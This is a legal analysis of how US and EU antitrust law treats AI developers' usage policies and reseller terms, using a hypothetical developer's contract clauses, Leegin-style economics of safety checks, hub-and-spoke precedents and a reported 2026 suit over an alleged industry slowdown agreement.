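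The appeals court had held that a jury could infer a conspiracy from a termination that followed complaints. The Supreme Court disagreed, because distributors naturally complain about cheaper rivals and suppliers need to hear from their distributors. A plaintiff must offer evidence that tends to exclude independent action and points to "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The evidence must show that the supplier sought the dealer's agreement and the dealer communicated it, not only that the dealer charged the suggested price.

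Spray-Rite won even under this standard. A Monsanto manager testified that the company had warned price-cutting distributors that they would not get adequate supplies of a new herbicide. One refused to raise its prices, but agreed after Monsanto complained to its parent company. There was also testimony that Monsanto had never discussed its criteria for distributors with Spray-Rite before ending the contract. A jury may doubt a developer's claim that it dropped a reseller for poor safety checks if the reseller first hears that reason after the termination.

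A usage policy in a contract easily counts as an agreement under *Monsanto*. The developer asks for the customer's acceptance, and the customer gives it by signing, clicking or, for Claude on Bedrock, using the model. A court can therefore examine the policy under section 1, but the existence of an agreement does not make the policy unlawful.

Cutting off a reseller without relying on an agreement is different. Suppose Tarnwick announces that it will not supply firms whose customers use its model to write malware, asks nobody to agree to this, and later closes a wrapper's account. That is a refusal to deal, which the FTC describes as lawful unless it results from an anticompetitive agreement with other firms or is part of a strategy to gain or keep a monopoly. But without promises from its resellers, Tarnwick could not sue them for breach or require them to check customers and pass on its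 bans. *Colgate* can protect a decision to stop supplying a reseller, but it cannot support clauses 2 and 3, which are promises. If Tarnwick suspends a reseller for breaking one of those clauses, the reseller can still challenge the clause.

Under EU law, an agreement requires a "concurrence of wills". In its *Guidelines on vertical restraints* (2022), the European Commission explains that firms have an agreement once they express, in any form, a joint intention to behave on the market in a specific way. The leading case involved Adalat, a heart medicine made by Bayer. Its price in France and Spain was about 40 percent below the British price, so wholesalers there exported it to Britain, and Bayer stopped filling their growing orders in full. The Commission treated this as an agreement not to export and fined Bayer. An EU court annulled the decision in 2000 because the wholesalers had never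 accepted an export ban and had kept looking for ways to obtain extra stock. The EU's highest court upheld that judgment in 2004.

The Commission recognizes two ways a firm can accept a supplier's policy. A firm accepts explicitly if its contract authorizes the supplier to adopt a binding policy later. Most usage policies work this way, since developers revise them without renegotiating with each customer. A firm accepts tacitly if the supplier requires its cooperation and the firm then carries out the policy. Standard terms also become an agreement once the other side accepts them, expressly or tacitly.

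Tacit acceptance makes an announced policy riskier in Europe than in the United States. An American reseller that quietly complies to keep its supply has not thereby agreed to anything. In the EU, the same compliance can help prove an agreement if the supplier required the reseller's cooperation. But Article 101 covers only agreements between businesses, which EU law calls undertakings. A person who subscribes to a wrapper for private use is not an undertaking, so Article 101 does not cover that person's contract with the wrapper, though it does cover the wrapper's promise to Tarnwick to put certain terms in that contract.

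### Is the firm in the middle independent?

If the firm that deals with customers is only the developer's agent, the developer is the seller and may set its prices and choose its customers. Justice Holmes pointed out this option in his *Dr Miles* dissent, and General Electric later used it to sell light bulbs.

General Electric's patents covered the modern tungsten lamp, and it had 69 percent of the American market in 1921. A court order had forbidden it to fix resale prices for those who bought its lamps. In 1912 it adopted a new system, under which it appointed more than 21,000 dealers as agents. Each lamp on their shelves belonged to General Electric until a customer bought it at the price the company set. The dealers earned a commission, paid for storage and local delivery, and guaranteed that customers would pay. General Electric bore the risk of fire, flood, obsolescence and falling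 prices.

The government argued that the system disguised price-fixing. In *United States v. General Electric Company* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the dealers were genuine agents because they did not pay for lamps until they sold them, and ownership passed directly from the company to the customer. An owner may sell to consumers through agents and fix the price the agents charge. The Court read *Dr Miles* as a case about controlling the price at which buyers resold goods they had already paid for in full.

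Union Oil used a similar system for gasoline in eight western states. Its dealers leased their stations for a year at a time and sold gasoline that the company still owned. One of them, Simpson, charged 27.9 cents a gallon instead of the required 29.9, and Union Oil refused to renew his lease for that reason alone. In *Simpson v. Union Oil Co. of California* (1964), Justice William Douglas wrote for the majority that such dealers were independent in almost everything except price. They paid their own operating costs, were liable for most losses of gasoline and earned less when retail prices fell. Douglas reasoned that if Union Oil could fix prices across a vast network by calling its dealers consignees, legality under antitrust law would depend on "clever draftsmanship".

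The majority declined to apply *General Electric* because it involved patents. Justice Potter Stewart dissented, saying that the two contracts were virtually indistinguishable and that nobody had previously thought the patents mattered to the ruling on agents. He read the precedent more accurately, since the 1926 opinion expressly covered the owner of an article "patented or otherwise". Still, because the majority cared about substance over labels, it is hard for a supplier to turn thousands of independent firms into agents just by calling them agents in a contract.

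Whether a reseller is truly an agent matters less in federal court than it once did. In *Simpson*, the Supreme Court condemned a system of price floors when these were unlawful per se. Since *Leegin*, a developer's price floors face the rule of reason even if its supposed agents turn out to be independent. In *Sylvania*, the Court had already stopped judging limits on customers and uses by who owns the goods. Agency could still matter for clause 1 in a state such as Maryland, but it will rarely determine whether clauses 2 to 4 are lawful.

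Agency matters more in the EU, which still applies a strict rule to price floors, but it is also harder to establish there. The Commission looks at who bears the commercial risk, whatever the parties call their contract. A true agent bears no significant risk from individual sales, such as unpaid bills or the cost of stock, and makes no significant investment of its own that is useful only for that line of business. If the principal requires the agent to carry out other activities in the same market, the principal must cover their cost. Whether a risk is significant depends on how it compares with the agent's commission, not with the value of the sales. General Electric's dealers would probably fail this test, because they guaranteed their customers' payments.

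If a firm passes the agency test, the principal may set its prices, territories and customers without infringing Article 101. The article still applies to some terms, including a ban on working for the principal's competitors that shuts rivals out of the market. Clause 5 also affects competition between suppliers, so Tarnwick could not rely on agency to protect it. The Commission adds that online platforms generally fail the test because they serve too many sellers to become part of any one seller's business and usually invest heavily at their own risk.

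On Bedrock, AWS has a different role for Claude than for Qwen. For Claude, it looks much like one of General Electric's dealers, because it collects the money for a sale between Anthropic and the customer. *Simpson* is a poor fit, since AWS is not a small dealer that a developer can coerce with a one-year lease. An American court would still ask who bears the loss when a customer does not pay, who pays for idle machines, and whether AWS may give a discount out of its own share. AWS's customer terms do not settle these points. Whatever the answers, AWS would probably not count as an agent under the EU test, because an agent does not itself supply the service it sells, and AWS runs Claude on machines it manages. AWS also sells for many other developers.

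AWS might not be a reseller of Claude even if it fails the agency test. The European Commission's block exemption for vertical agreements, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022), created a category for "online intermediation services", which help businesses start direct transactions with customers. A platform can belong to this category even if it collects the payments. Under the regulation, such a platform supplies its own service to the developer and cannot count as a buyer of the developer's product. If AWS fell into this category, the price of Claude would be Anthropic's own selling price, not a resale price. Bedrock is hard to classify because it runs the model as well as introducing the customer.

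This classification can take an agreement outside the block exemption. The exemption normally excludes agreements between competitors, with exceptions for some suppliers that also sell directly to customers, but a platform that competes with the sellers it hosts cannot use those exceptions. AWS trains its own Nova models, so its agreement with a rival developer would probably need an individual assessment under Article 101.

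AWS sells Qwen as an independent seller, not as a developer's agent. The software firm that sells the insurer a claims program is independent too. It sets its own price and has to pay for its use of the model even if the insurer never pays. To make such a firm its agent in the EU, Tarnwick would have to take over the firm's commercial risks, not just change the title of the contract. Few developers would want to do that for every firm that builds a product on their model.

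### Does anyone resell anything?

A druggist who bought a bottle of Dr. Miles's medicine owned it and could hand it to the next buyer. The maker of the claims program owns nothing comparable, and the program stops working if Tarnwick closes the account. A cloud distributor may have a copy of the model on its machines, but it sells customers only the use of that copy.

This weakens part of the reasoning in *Dr Miles*. Hughes's common-law argument depended on the seller having parted with the goods. Tarnwick has not parted with its model, and it or its distributor performs a new service for each request. For the same reason, the doctrine of exhaustion, which limits patent and copyright claims over copies already sold, has little application. Hughes's comparison with a cartel is unaffected because it does not depend on ownership. If Tarnwick set a minimum price for access, wrappers could no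 longer undercut one another on it, just as druggists could not on medicine.

The customer keeps only the output. Clause 5 still applies to that text after delivery, so it resembles the restraint Hughes rejected more than clause 2 does. Clause 2 mostly limits what people may ask the model to do.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers services as well as goods. Its text does not mention goods, whereas Congress expressly limited section 3 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which restricts certain exclusive deals, to goods and other commodities. The Supreme Court applied section 1 to lawyers' fees in 1975. In 2018 it applied the section to American Express's contracts with shops, which discouraged them from steering customers toward cheaper cards. American Express won under the rule of reason, but the Court did not exempt its contracts on the ground that it sold a service.

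Licenses are not exempt either. In *General Electric*, the Court also examined a patent license that let the company set Westinghouse's prices for lamps that Westinghouse made. The Court upheld the license because of General Electric's patent rights, so a developer that relies on secrecy and contracts cannot simply invoke that ruling.

EU law is clearer on paper. The block exemption defines a vertical agreement as one about the conditions on which firms buy, sell or resell "certain goods or services". One of the Commission's examples is a firm that sells a service to another firm that uses it as an input, as a wrapper uses a model. Both the input and the finished service count as the subject of the agreement, so it doesn't help Tarnwick to argue that the insurer buys a claims program rather than access to a model.

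The guidelines give an example of a flow-down clause. A copyright owner may require software resellers to sell only on condition that the next buyer, whether a reseller or an end user, does not infringe the copyright. If this duty restricts competition at all, the Commission treats it as covered by the block exemption. Clause 2 bans far more than copyright infringement, but the example shows that sellers can pass a duty about use down a chain of sales and stay within the exemption.

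The exemption applies less clearly to some contracts for models. The better view is that a customer who pays for access buys a service, which the exemption covers. Paying for access can also look like renting a model, and the exemption does not cover rentals of goods, because nobody buys the goods. The exemption covers terms on intellectual property only if they are not the main object of the agreement. Ordinary API access should meet that condition, but a contract that licenses a copy of the model to a cloud distributor may not.

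Clause 5 may also fall outside the block exemption. The Commission excludes bans on independent research and development from the exemption, even when they appear in a sales contract. Clause 5 is narrower than such a ban, since a reseller may still build a rival model without using Tarnwick's, but it also restricts what the reseller develops rather than how it sells access. If the exemption does not apply, Tarnwick would have to defend the clause on its own merits under Article 101.

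## Do the reasons for judging price floors carry over to use terms?

Under the rule of reason, courts judge a restraint by its effect on competition, so Tarnwick's lawyers need to explain its clauses in economic terms. They would probably start with *Leegin*, where the Supreme Court explained when a price floor helps customers and when it hurts them. Part of that explanation applies to safety terms, but the rest assumes that whoever benefits from a restraint also buys the product, whereas a ban on malware mostly protects people who don't buy it.

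### Leegin's case for and against price floors

The best-known defense of price floors is that they prevent free riding. The U.S. Supreme Court described a shop that pays for a fine showroom, product demonstrations and trained staff. A customer learns about the product there, then buys it from a discounter that has paid for none of this. The first shop loses sales and cuts its service below the level customers want. If neither shop can go below a set price, the discounter loses its price advantage, and the shops compete on service. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner* argued that large internet retailers had made price floors more useful for preventing free riding.

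The Court gave two other reasons. A price floor can encourage shops to invest in an unknown brand, because discounters cannot later undercut them and wipe out their return. It can also encourage effort that is hard to specify in a contract. The manufacturer guarantees shops a good margin, threatens to drop those that perform poorly, and lets each shop work out how best to sell.

The main argument against price floors is that they can support cartels. When manufacturers secretly agree on prices, each is tempted to cheat by cutting its wholesale price. A price floor removes much of the gain from cheating, since shops cannot pass the cut on to customers, and it makes cheating easier to detect. Retailers can also form a cartel and make the manufacturer enforce it. A dominant retailer may demand a price floor to hold back a more efficient competitor, and a powerful manufacturer may use guaranteed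 margins to reward shops for not stocking smaller brands. Justice Breyer added in his dissent that price floors prevent dealers from cutting prices when demand falls, and may lead them to spend money on service that many customers would happily give up for a discount.

The majority treated the manufacturer's self-interest as evidence that customers gain from a price floor. A retailer's margin is a cost to the manufacturer, much like shipping, so a manufacturer acting alone should want a price floor only if better service will win more customers than the higher price drives away. Breyer largely agreed, except for concentrated industries, where a manufacturer may want a price floor to keep wholesale prices stable.

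### A reseller that skips the checks

Suppose two wrappers, Alder and Birch, sell similar programs built on Tarnwick's model. Each spends $900 per customer per year on access and running costs. Alder spends another $50 on identity checks and monitoring, and charges $1,000. Birch skips the checks and charges $940. To an honest customer, the programs look alike except that Birch's is cheaper and does not require a copy of a passport, so Alder loses customers. If Alder matches Birch's price, it loses $10 per customer, so it has to drop the checks or leave the business.

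Suppose also that one customer in 1,000 would use the model to break into other people's computers. The break-ins would cost the victims $200,000 and Tarnwick $20,000 in investigations and lost business. If checks stop that customer, checking 1,000 customers costs $50,000 and prevents $220,000 in harm. But the wrappers bear none of that harm, and as long as Birch sells unchecked access, Alder's spending prevents very little of it, because anyone Alder turns away can sign up with Birch the same day.

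In that respect the problem is worse than the one in *Leegin*. A showroom is still useful to customers when the shop next door has none, but an identity check at one reseller achieves little if another reseller doesn't require one. Birch saves money by leaving Tarnwick and strangers to bear a risk, which economists call an externality. Birch is free riding only to the extent that both wrappers depend on the model's reputation and Alder alone pays to protect it.

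The table compares four versions of Tarnwick's contract, on the assumption that competition brings the price down to $960 if every reseller has to run checks.

| Terms in the contract | Price per customer | Profit with checks | Profit without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clause 1 nor clause 3 | $940 | −$10 | $40 |
| Clause 1 only (price floor) | $1,000 | $50 | $100 |
| Clause 3 only (checks) | $960 | $10 | $60, until Tarnwick finds out |
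| Both clauses | $1,000 | $50 | $100, until Tarnwick finds out |

With the price floor alone, Alder can afford the checks but earns $50 more per customer by dropping them. Under *Leegin*'s reasoning, resellers who cannot compete on price will compete on service, but they will choose services that attract customers, such as faster support. Few customers choose a supplier because it checks them thoroughly. A price floor therefore gives resellers a margin but does not require them to screen customers. Clause 3 requires screening directly, and customers pay $40 less than under the price floor.

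The price floor's one real advantage is that it makes clause 3 easier to enforce. Skipping the checks for a year saves a reseller $50 per customer, whatever price it charges. The reseller will weigh that saving against the profit it would lose if Tarnwick caught it and ended its contract. If a reseller expects to stay in business for five more years and earns $10 per customer each year, it risks only $50 per customer, so even certain detection would barely deter it. If it earns $50 a year, it risks $250, so skipping the checks loses money on average when the chance of detection is above one in five. This is the Court's point about effort that is hard to describe in a contract, and it applies better to monitoring than to identity checks. Tarnwick can easily find out whether a reseller asked for a passport, but it can't easily tell how carefully someone read the alerts.

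Tarnwick could give resellers something to lose without setting their prices, though. It could hold a deposit that a reseller forfeits for skipping checks, or pay resellers $50 for each customer they verify. It could also verify customers itself. Tarnwick would have to spend money or effort on these options, while customers pay for a price floor. That could explain why a developer would prefer a price floor, and it gives a court good reason to be skeptical when the developer says it needs one for safety.

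### Leegin's three warning signs

The Court told judges to look more closely at a price floor if many competing manufacturers use one, if retailers pushed for it, or if the manufacturer or retailer behind it has market power. Market power is roughly the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing too many customers to competitors.

Price floors are more of a concern when they are widespread. If only Tarnwick set one, buyers who disliked the price could switch to another developer's model. If all the leading developers did, buyers would not have that option, and the floors might be supporting a cartel. The same test is misleading for clause 2. Davidson and colleagues found that all five developers they studied banned illegal activity and harm to children, so bans like Tarnwick's are already close to universal. But developers have obvious reasons to ban serious crimes without consulting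 one another, and the bans work better when criminals cannot switch to a more lenient supplier.

The warning sign becomes useful again where bans extend to lawful work. If every developer also refused to help with authorized security testing, testers would have lost a choice that competition might have given them. Clause 3 is somewhere in between. Some honest customers dislike being monitored, as the objections to Anthropic's arrangement on Bedrock showed, and for now they can choose other models. If all developers required the same monitoring, a court would have more reason to ask how that came about.

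Pressure from retailers would count heavily against clause 1. If Tarnwick set a price floor because a large cloud distributor asked for one after losing business to cheaper wrappers, it would be protecting that distributor at customers' expense. Clause 2 raises little such suspicion, because it is hard to see what a reseller would gain from a ban on weapons work.

Large distributors could use clause 3 to put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Suppose a monitoring system costs $200,000 a year to run. A distributor with 100,000 customers pays $2 per customer, while a wrapper with 100 customers pays $2,000 per customer. The distributor might welcome a duty that its small competitors cannot afford, so emails showing it lobbied for clause 3 would hurt Tarnwick in court. Tarnwick could reduce the problem by offering small resellers a shared checking service or scaling the duty to the risk.

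The Court was also less concerned about a price floor when the manufacturer proposed it, since manufacturers normally want distribution to be cheap. This reasoning is weaker for AI developers, because many of them sell directly to the same customers as their resellers and may gain business when a reseller's costs go up.

Market power makes clause 1 more dangerous in the way the Court described, because a leading developer could use guaranteed margins to make resellers neglect other models. Under clause 3, a powerful developer could impose costs that resellers would otherwise refuse, and could learn which customers are worth approaching directly. Tarnwick's clause limits this risk by requiring reports only on serious breaches. Market power matters least for the core of clause 2 because, although it makes the bans harder to avoid, Tarnwick earns nothing extra by refusing to help someone build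 a bomb.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A use term leaves resellers free to compete on price. If Alder automates its checks and cuts their cost from $50 to $20, it can pass on the saving, which a price floor would prevent. Breyer worried that price floors hold back efficient dealers in this way. The majority replied that non-price restraints can be worse, because they may end competition on both price and service. An exclusive territory can do that because it leaves customers with a single dealer, but a ban on malware does not.

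A use term also removes some sales on purpose, which makes output a poor measure of its merit. Courts and economists often use output to judge restraints. In *Leegin*, the Court reserved the per se rule for restraints that almost always "restrict competition and decrease output", and MacKay and Smith looked for lower output as evidence that price floors do harm. Suppose clause 3 raises the price from $940 to $960, and Tarnwick's resellers lose eleven of their 1,000 customers, ten of them honest and one an attacker. Output has fallen, but the honest customers each lose less than $20 in value, because they were willing to pay $940 but not $960, while the attacker would have caused $220,000 in harm.

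A safety term can stop some attackers and still not be worthwhile. If only one customer in 100,000 were an attacker, the checks would cost $5 million for each attack prevented, and the same clause would be a waste of money. Output would fall whether or not the clause was worthwhile, so a court could not judge it by output alone. The court would need evidence of how often people misuse the model, how much damage they do and how many of them the checks catch. It should also count lost sales to honest customers separately from lost sales to criminals, since only the former are a cost.

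Output can also mislead in the other direction. A hospital or bank may buy access only because it trusts the developer to keep criminals out, in which case a use term increases sales. This is the closest a safety term comes to the benefits in *Leegin*, and it would be Tarnwick's easiest argument if Tarnwick had customers willing to testify that they bought for this reason.

The most important difference is that outsiders may receive most of the benefit of a use term. The Department of Justice wrote that a manufacturer naturally tries to win sales "by better serving consumers' interests", and it listed demonstrations, convenient locations and knowledgeable staff among the things consumers value. Buyers get those services themselves and can decide whether they are worth the price, but the owner of a hacked computer is not a buyer and has no say in what Birch charges. In the example, Tarnwick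 saves only $20,000 from checks that cost $50,000, so a developer interested only in profit might not bother with them, even though they are good for society. With use terms, then, the developer's self-interest is not a reliable guide to whether the restraint is worth having.

Screening gives honest buyers some benefit, because one user's breach can make a wrapper lose its whole supply, and the wrapper's other customers would then lose their service. A developer can fairly describe this as a benefit within the market, but it is uncertain whether an American court may count the benefit to people outside the market.

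Finally, a use term can disguise the exclusion of a rival more easily than a price floor can. A price floor is a number in a schedule, so its requirement is clear, but the effect of a use term depends on how the developer interprets it and against whom the developer enforces it. Tarnwick could interpret its ban on attacking computer systems broadly enough to cut off a security firm that competes with its own security product, while tolerating the same work from firms that don't compete with it. Clauses 2 and 3 could therefore restrict competitors as clause 5 does, but less openly. Breyer asked how easily courts could separate beneficial price floors from harmful ones. To do the same for use terms, courts would have to look beyond the contract and compare the firms the developer cut off with those it left alone.

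The case for clauses 2 and 3 is stronger than *Leegin*'s case for price floors in one respect, because the clauses restrict competition between resellers much less, so Tarnwick has less to justify. But the Court in *Leegin* did not rely on the justification Tarnwick would most like to give, which is the safety of other people.

### When several developers adopt the same terms

A ban on weapons work would do little to help a price cartel, because it doesn't reveal anyone's prices. But developers could agree to stop competing on the terms themselves. Some buyers want fewer restrictions or less monitoring, and a developer can win their business by offering more lenient terms. If all the large developers agreed to apply clause 3, those buyers would lose that option and every reseller would face the same extra cost.

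Similar terms do not prove that developers agreed on them. Developers face the same criminals and many of the same laws, and they publish their policies, so they can copy one another without communicating. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the facts alleged showed only parallel behavior. A plaintiff needs more, such as private messages between the developers, or conduct that would make no sense unless each knew the others would do the same.

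Safety terms make that second kind of evidence hard to interpret. A developer that imposes costly checks alone may lose customers to one that does not, just as Alder loses them to Birch, so it has an honest reason to say that it will act only if its rivals do too. But competitors also form illegal agreements by saying "we will if you will". An agreement made for safety is still an agreement, though the motive may affect how a court judges it.

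Competitors can also reach an agreement through a firm they all deal with, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The classic case is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a powerful Texas theater chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they require theaters showing their films after the first run to charge at least 25 cents and not to show the main films in double features. The letter combined a price floor with a limit on how theaters used the films. The distributors largely complied in several cities. No direct evidence showed that they had talked to one another, but the Court allowed an agreement to be inferred because each knew that the others had received the same proposal and that it would work only if they all joined. The Court added that it was enough for each distributor to join the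 plan knowing that it called for joint action.

In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the go-between was a retailer worried about warehouse clubs that sold toys cheaply. It persuaded leading toy makers not to sell the clubs the products it carried. The toy makers had been trying to sell more through the clubs and were reluctant to give up those sales unless their competitors did too, so Toys "R" Us passed assurances between them. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had agreed with one another through the retailer.

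The e-books case shows that ordinary contracts can serve the same purpose. Before it launched the iPad in 2010, Apple signed similar contracts with five of the six largest American publishers. These let the publishers set retail prices up to certain caps but required them to match any lower price another store charged for the same book. Amazon was then selling many new titles for $9.99. Matching that price would be costly for the publishers unless they also took control of prices at Amazon, which they soon did. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York held that Apple had organized an agreement among the publishers to raise prices. Apple argued that its contracts were vertical, but the court looked at the horizontal agreement they helped create.

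AWS could play this role because it distributes models from most of the large developers. It can set its own rules for customers and negotiate monitoring separately with each developer. It would take a much greater risk by telling OpenAI that Anthropic would accept a new rule if OpenAI did. Tarnwick should not ask a cloud distributor to find out whether other developers will adopt clause 3.

These cases do not make every joint safety rule per se unlawful. Apple and the publishers affected prices directly, and the toy makers withheld products from low-priced competitors of Toys "R" Us. An agreement that bans only help with biological weapons has a much better justification and takes little of value from honest buyers, so a court might well apply the rule of reason. An agreement on which customers to refuse, or on how much monitoring to impose, would be harder to defend.

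### The class action of September 2026

American consumers are already suing over an alleged safety agreement between developers, though it concerns the pace of development rather than use terms. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes his request that the US government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed support the same day.

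According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Altman replied on the legal point two days after the essay. He wrote that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements, but "we do not believe we need to wait" for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

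Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California on September 18. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, and they ask for triple damages and an injunction. They argue that the alleged agreement harms subscribers because a subscription is worth less if its model improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

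*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and object only to an agreement to do so. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake. They also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories saw that pressure as a reason for governments to step in, but the plaintiffs use it as evidence that no company would have slowed down alone.

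The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The waiver request is weak evidence, since careful companies ask about the law before they act. The essay and the replies are stronger evidence. *Interstate Circuit* also involved an open invitation to competitors who could all see who else had received it. But the film distributors in that case then changed their contracts, while public support for an idea does not commit a company to slow anything down. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work may matter more than the essay, depending on what the companies were working on.

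The case is at an early stage. Levine (2026) wrote in an October 3 update to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers. As of early December, the court appears not to have ruled on whether the companies broke the law.

The waiver has made little visible progress either. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

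Many specialists think developers can do useful work together without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Many wanted guidance from the authorities, however, and several favored business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described.

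Tarnwick needs no waiver to put clauses 2 and 3 in its own contracts, because one developer's terms for its resellers are not an agreement with other developers. It should keep records showing that it wrote the clauses for its own reasons, and it can publish the clauses for others to copy. If it wants its competitors to promise to adopt them, it would be wise to ask for a business review letter before raising the idea with them.

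## How would a US court judge a safety-related use term?

Suppose Tarnwick cuts off Birch, the wrapper that skipped the identity checks, and Birch sues, arguing that clause 3 is an unreasonable restraint of trade under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023) that section 1 also covers contracts in which one side dictates the terms, so Tarnwick cannot answer that Birch merely accepted a standard form. The judge would then apply the rule of reason, probably in the order that the Supreme Court used in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a case about shops steering customers toward cheaper cards.

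| Question | Who must prove it | What the proof looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Does the term substantially harm competition in a defined market? | Plaintiff | Higher prices, lower output or worse quality; or market power plus some evidence of harm |
| Does the term help the developer compete? | Developer | A genuine reason, such as lower costs or a product that buyers prefer |
| Would a less harmful term do the same job? | Plaintiff | A workable alternative |
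| Does the harm still outweigh the benefit? | Plaintiff, in the courts that ask | Everything above, weighed together |

Few plaintiffs get past the first question. According to briefs that the Ninth Circuit cited, courts disposed of 90 percent of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 at that stage, and 97 percent of those since 1999. Tarnwick may therefore win without explaining its safety reasons.

### The market and the developer's power in it

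Birch has to define the market in which clause 3 harms competition. The majority in *American Express* required this for vertical restraints because they often pose no risk to competition unless the firm imposing them has market power, and a court cannot measure that power without knowing which products compete. Justice Breyer and three other dissenters thought a plaintiff could sometimes skip this step by proving actual harm.

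A market includes whatever buyers would accept as a substitute. Many models can summarize an insurance claim, but a firm that writes complex software may consider only the best two or three. Birch would therefore propose a market for access to the most capable models, and Tarnwick a wider one that includes open models, which anyone can download and run.

The best market definition for Birch would be access to Tarnwick's model alone, where Tarnwick has a share of 100 percent. Epic, which makes the video game *Fortnite*, proposed markets limited to Apple's devices when it challenged Apple's rule that iPhone apps may reach users only through Apple's own store. The Ninth Circuit rejected those markets because Epic had not shown that buyers were unaware of the rule when they chose an iPhone. Birch would have the same problem if clause 3 was in the contract it signed. It would have a better argument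 if Tarnwick had revised its policy to add the clause after Birch had built its product, provided that moving to another model was expensive.

Tarnwick also differs from Apple because it supplies its technology to many independent firms. When Epic sued Google over its app store, the same court let Epic propose markets limited to Android. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google as Epic Games prevails* reports that the judges contrasted Apple's integrated system with Android, which Google licenses to other companies.

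Market shares for model access are rough estimates. *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts Anthropic at 40 percent of the enterprise market at the end of 2025, OpenAI at 27 percent and Google at 21 percent. These figures are a year old and come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so a court would want an independent economist's estimate. The ranking also changes quickly, since OpenAI led before Anthropic and Google grew. The leaders also depend on how narrowly the market is defined. For AI coding tools, Brookings cites an estimate that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor had roughly equal shares, together more than 70 percent.

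It is uncertain whether a 40 percent share is enough for market power. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Apple had market power because it had 52 to 57 percent of mobile game transactions and barriers kept competitors out. American Express had only 26.4 percent of the credit card market, but the trial judge found that it had market power because it had raised its merchant fees 20 times in five years without losing a large merchant. The Supreme Court's majority did not think the increases proved a power to charge anticompetitive prices.

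A leading developer falls between those two companies. The huge cost of training a model keeps most newcomers out, which helps Birch. But Brookings points out that a firm cut off by one developer can move its product to an equally capable model from another. Startups also welcome cheap Chinese open models, though large companies' own programmers rarely use them. A judge could reasonably decide either way about a developer with 40 percent of the market, but would be very unlikely to find market power in one with 3 percent.

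### Harm to competition

Birch must show that clause 3 harms competition, not just that it harmed Birch. In *American Express*, the government showed that merchants were paying higher fees and that the company had not spent all of the increase on rewards for cardholders, but this was not enough. The majority replied that a card network sells one product, a transaction, to a merchant and a cardholder at the same time, so the government had to prove harm in the market as a whole. The number of card transactions had grown by 30 percent between 2008 and 2013, and higher fees could reflect a more valuable service.

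A developer that sells access to a wrapper does not serve two groups in this way, although a cloud marketplace might. The point about value applies more widely. If clause 3 raises a wrapper's price from $940 to $960, as in the earlier example, Tarnwick will say that the extra $20 pays for a better service, and Birch will have to show that it does not.

The Ninth Circuit was more willing to find harm in Apple's case, even though Epic had not shown that output fell. Apple's store had earned operating margins above 75 percent for years, and its rules kept out other stores that might have differed on price, security or privacy. Birch could similarly argue that Tarnwick had taken away something honest customers valued, such as cheap access without handing over a passport. It would need some of those customers to testify, and its case would be stronger still with evidence that clause 3 had driven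 many small wrappers out of business and that the survivors had raised their prices by more than the checks cost.

### Does harm to outsiders count?

If Birch proves harm, Tarnwick has to justify the clause. It will probably argue that the checks prevent break-ins, but most of that benefit goes to people who have never bought anything from Tarnwick. Birch would object that antitrust law does not recognize this kind of benefit, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

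The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the Society argued that competition on price would lead to inferior work and endanger the public. The trial judge made no finding on whether this was true, and in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court held that none was necessary. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, in safety as well as in price, and that courts could not reopen that decision for one industry.

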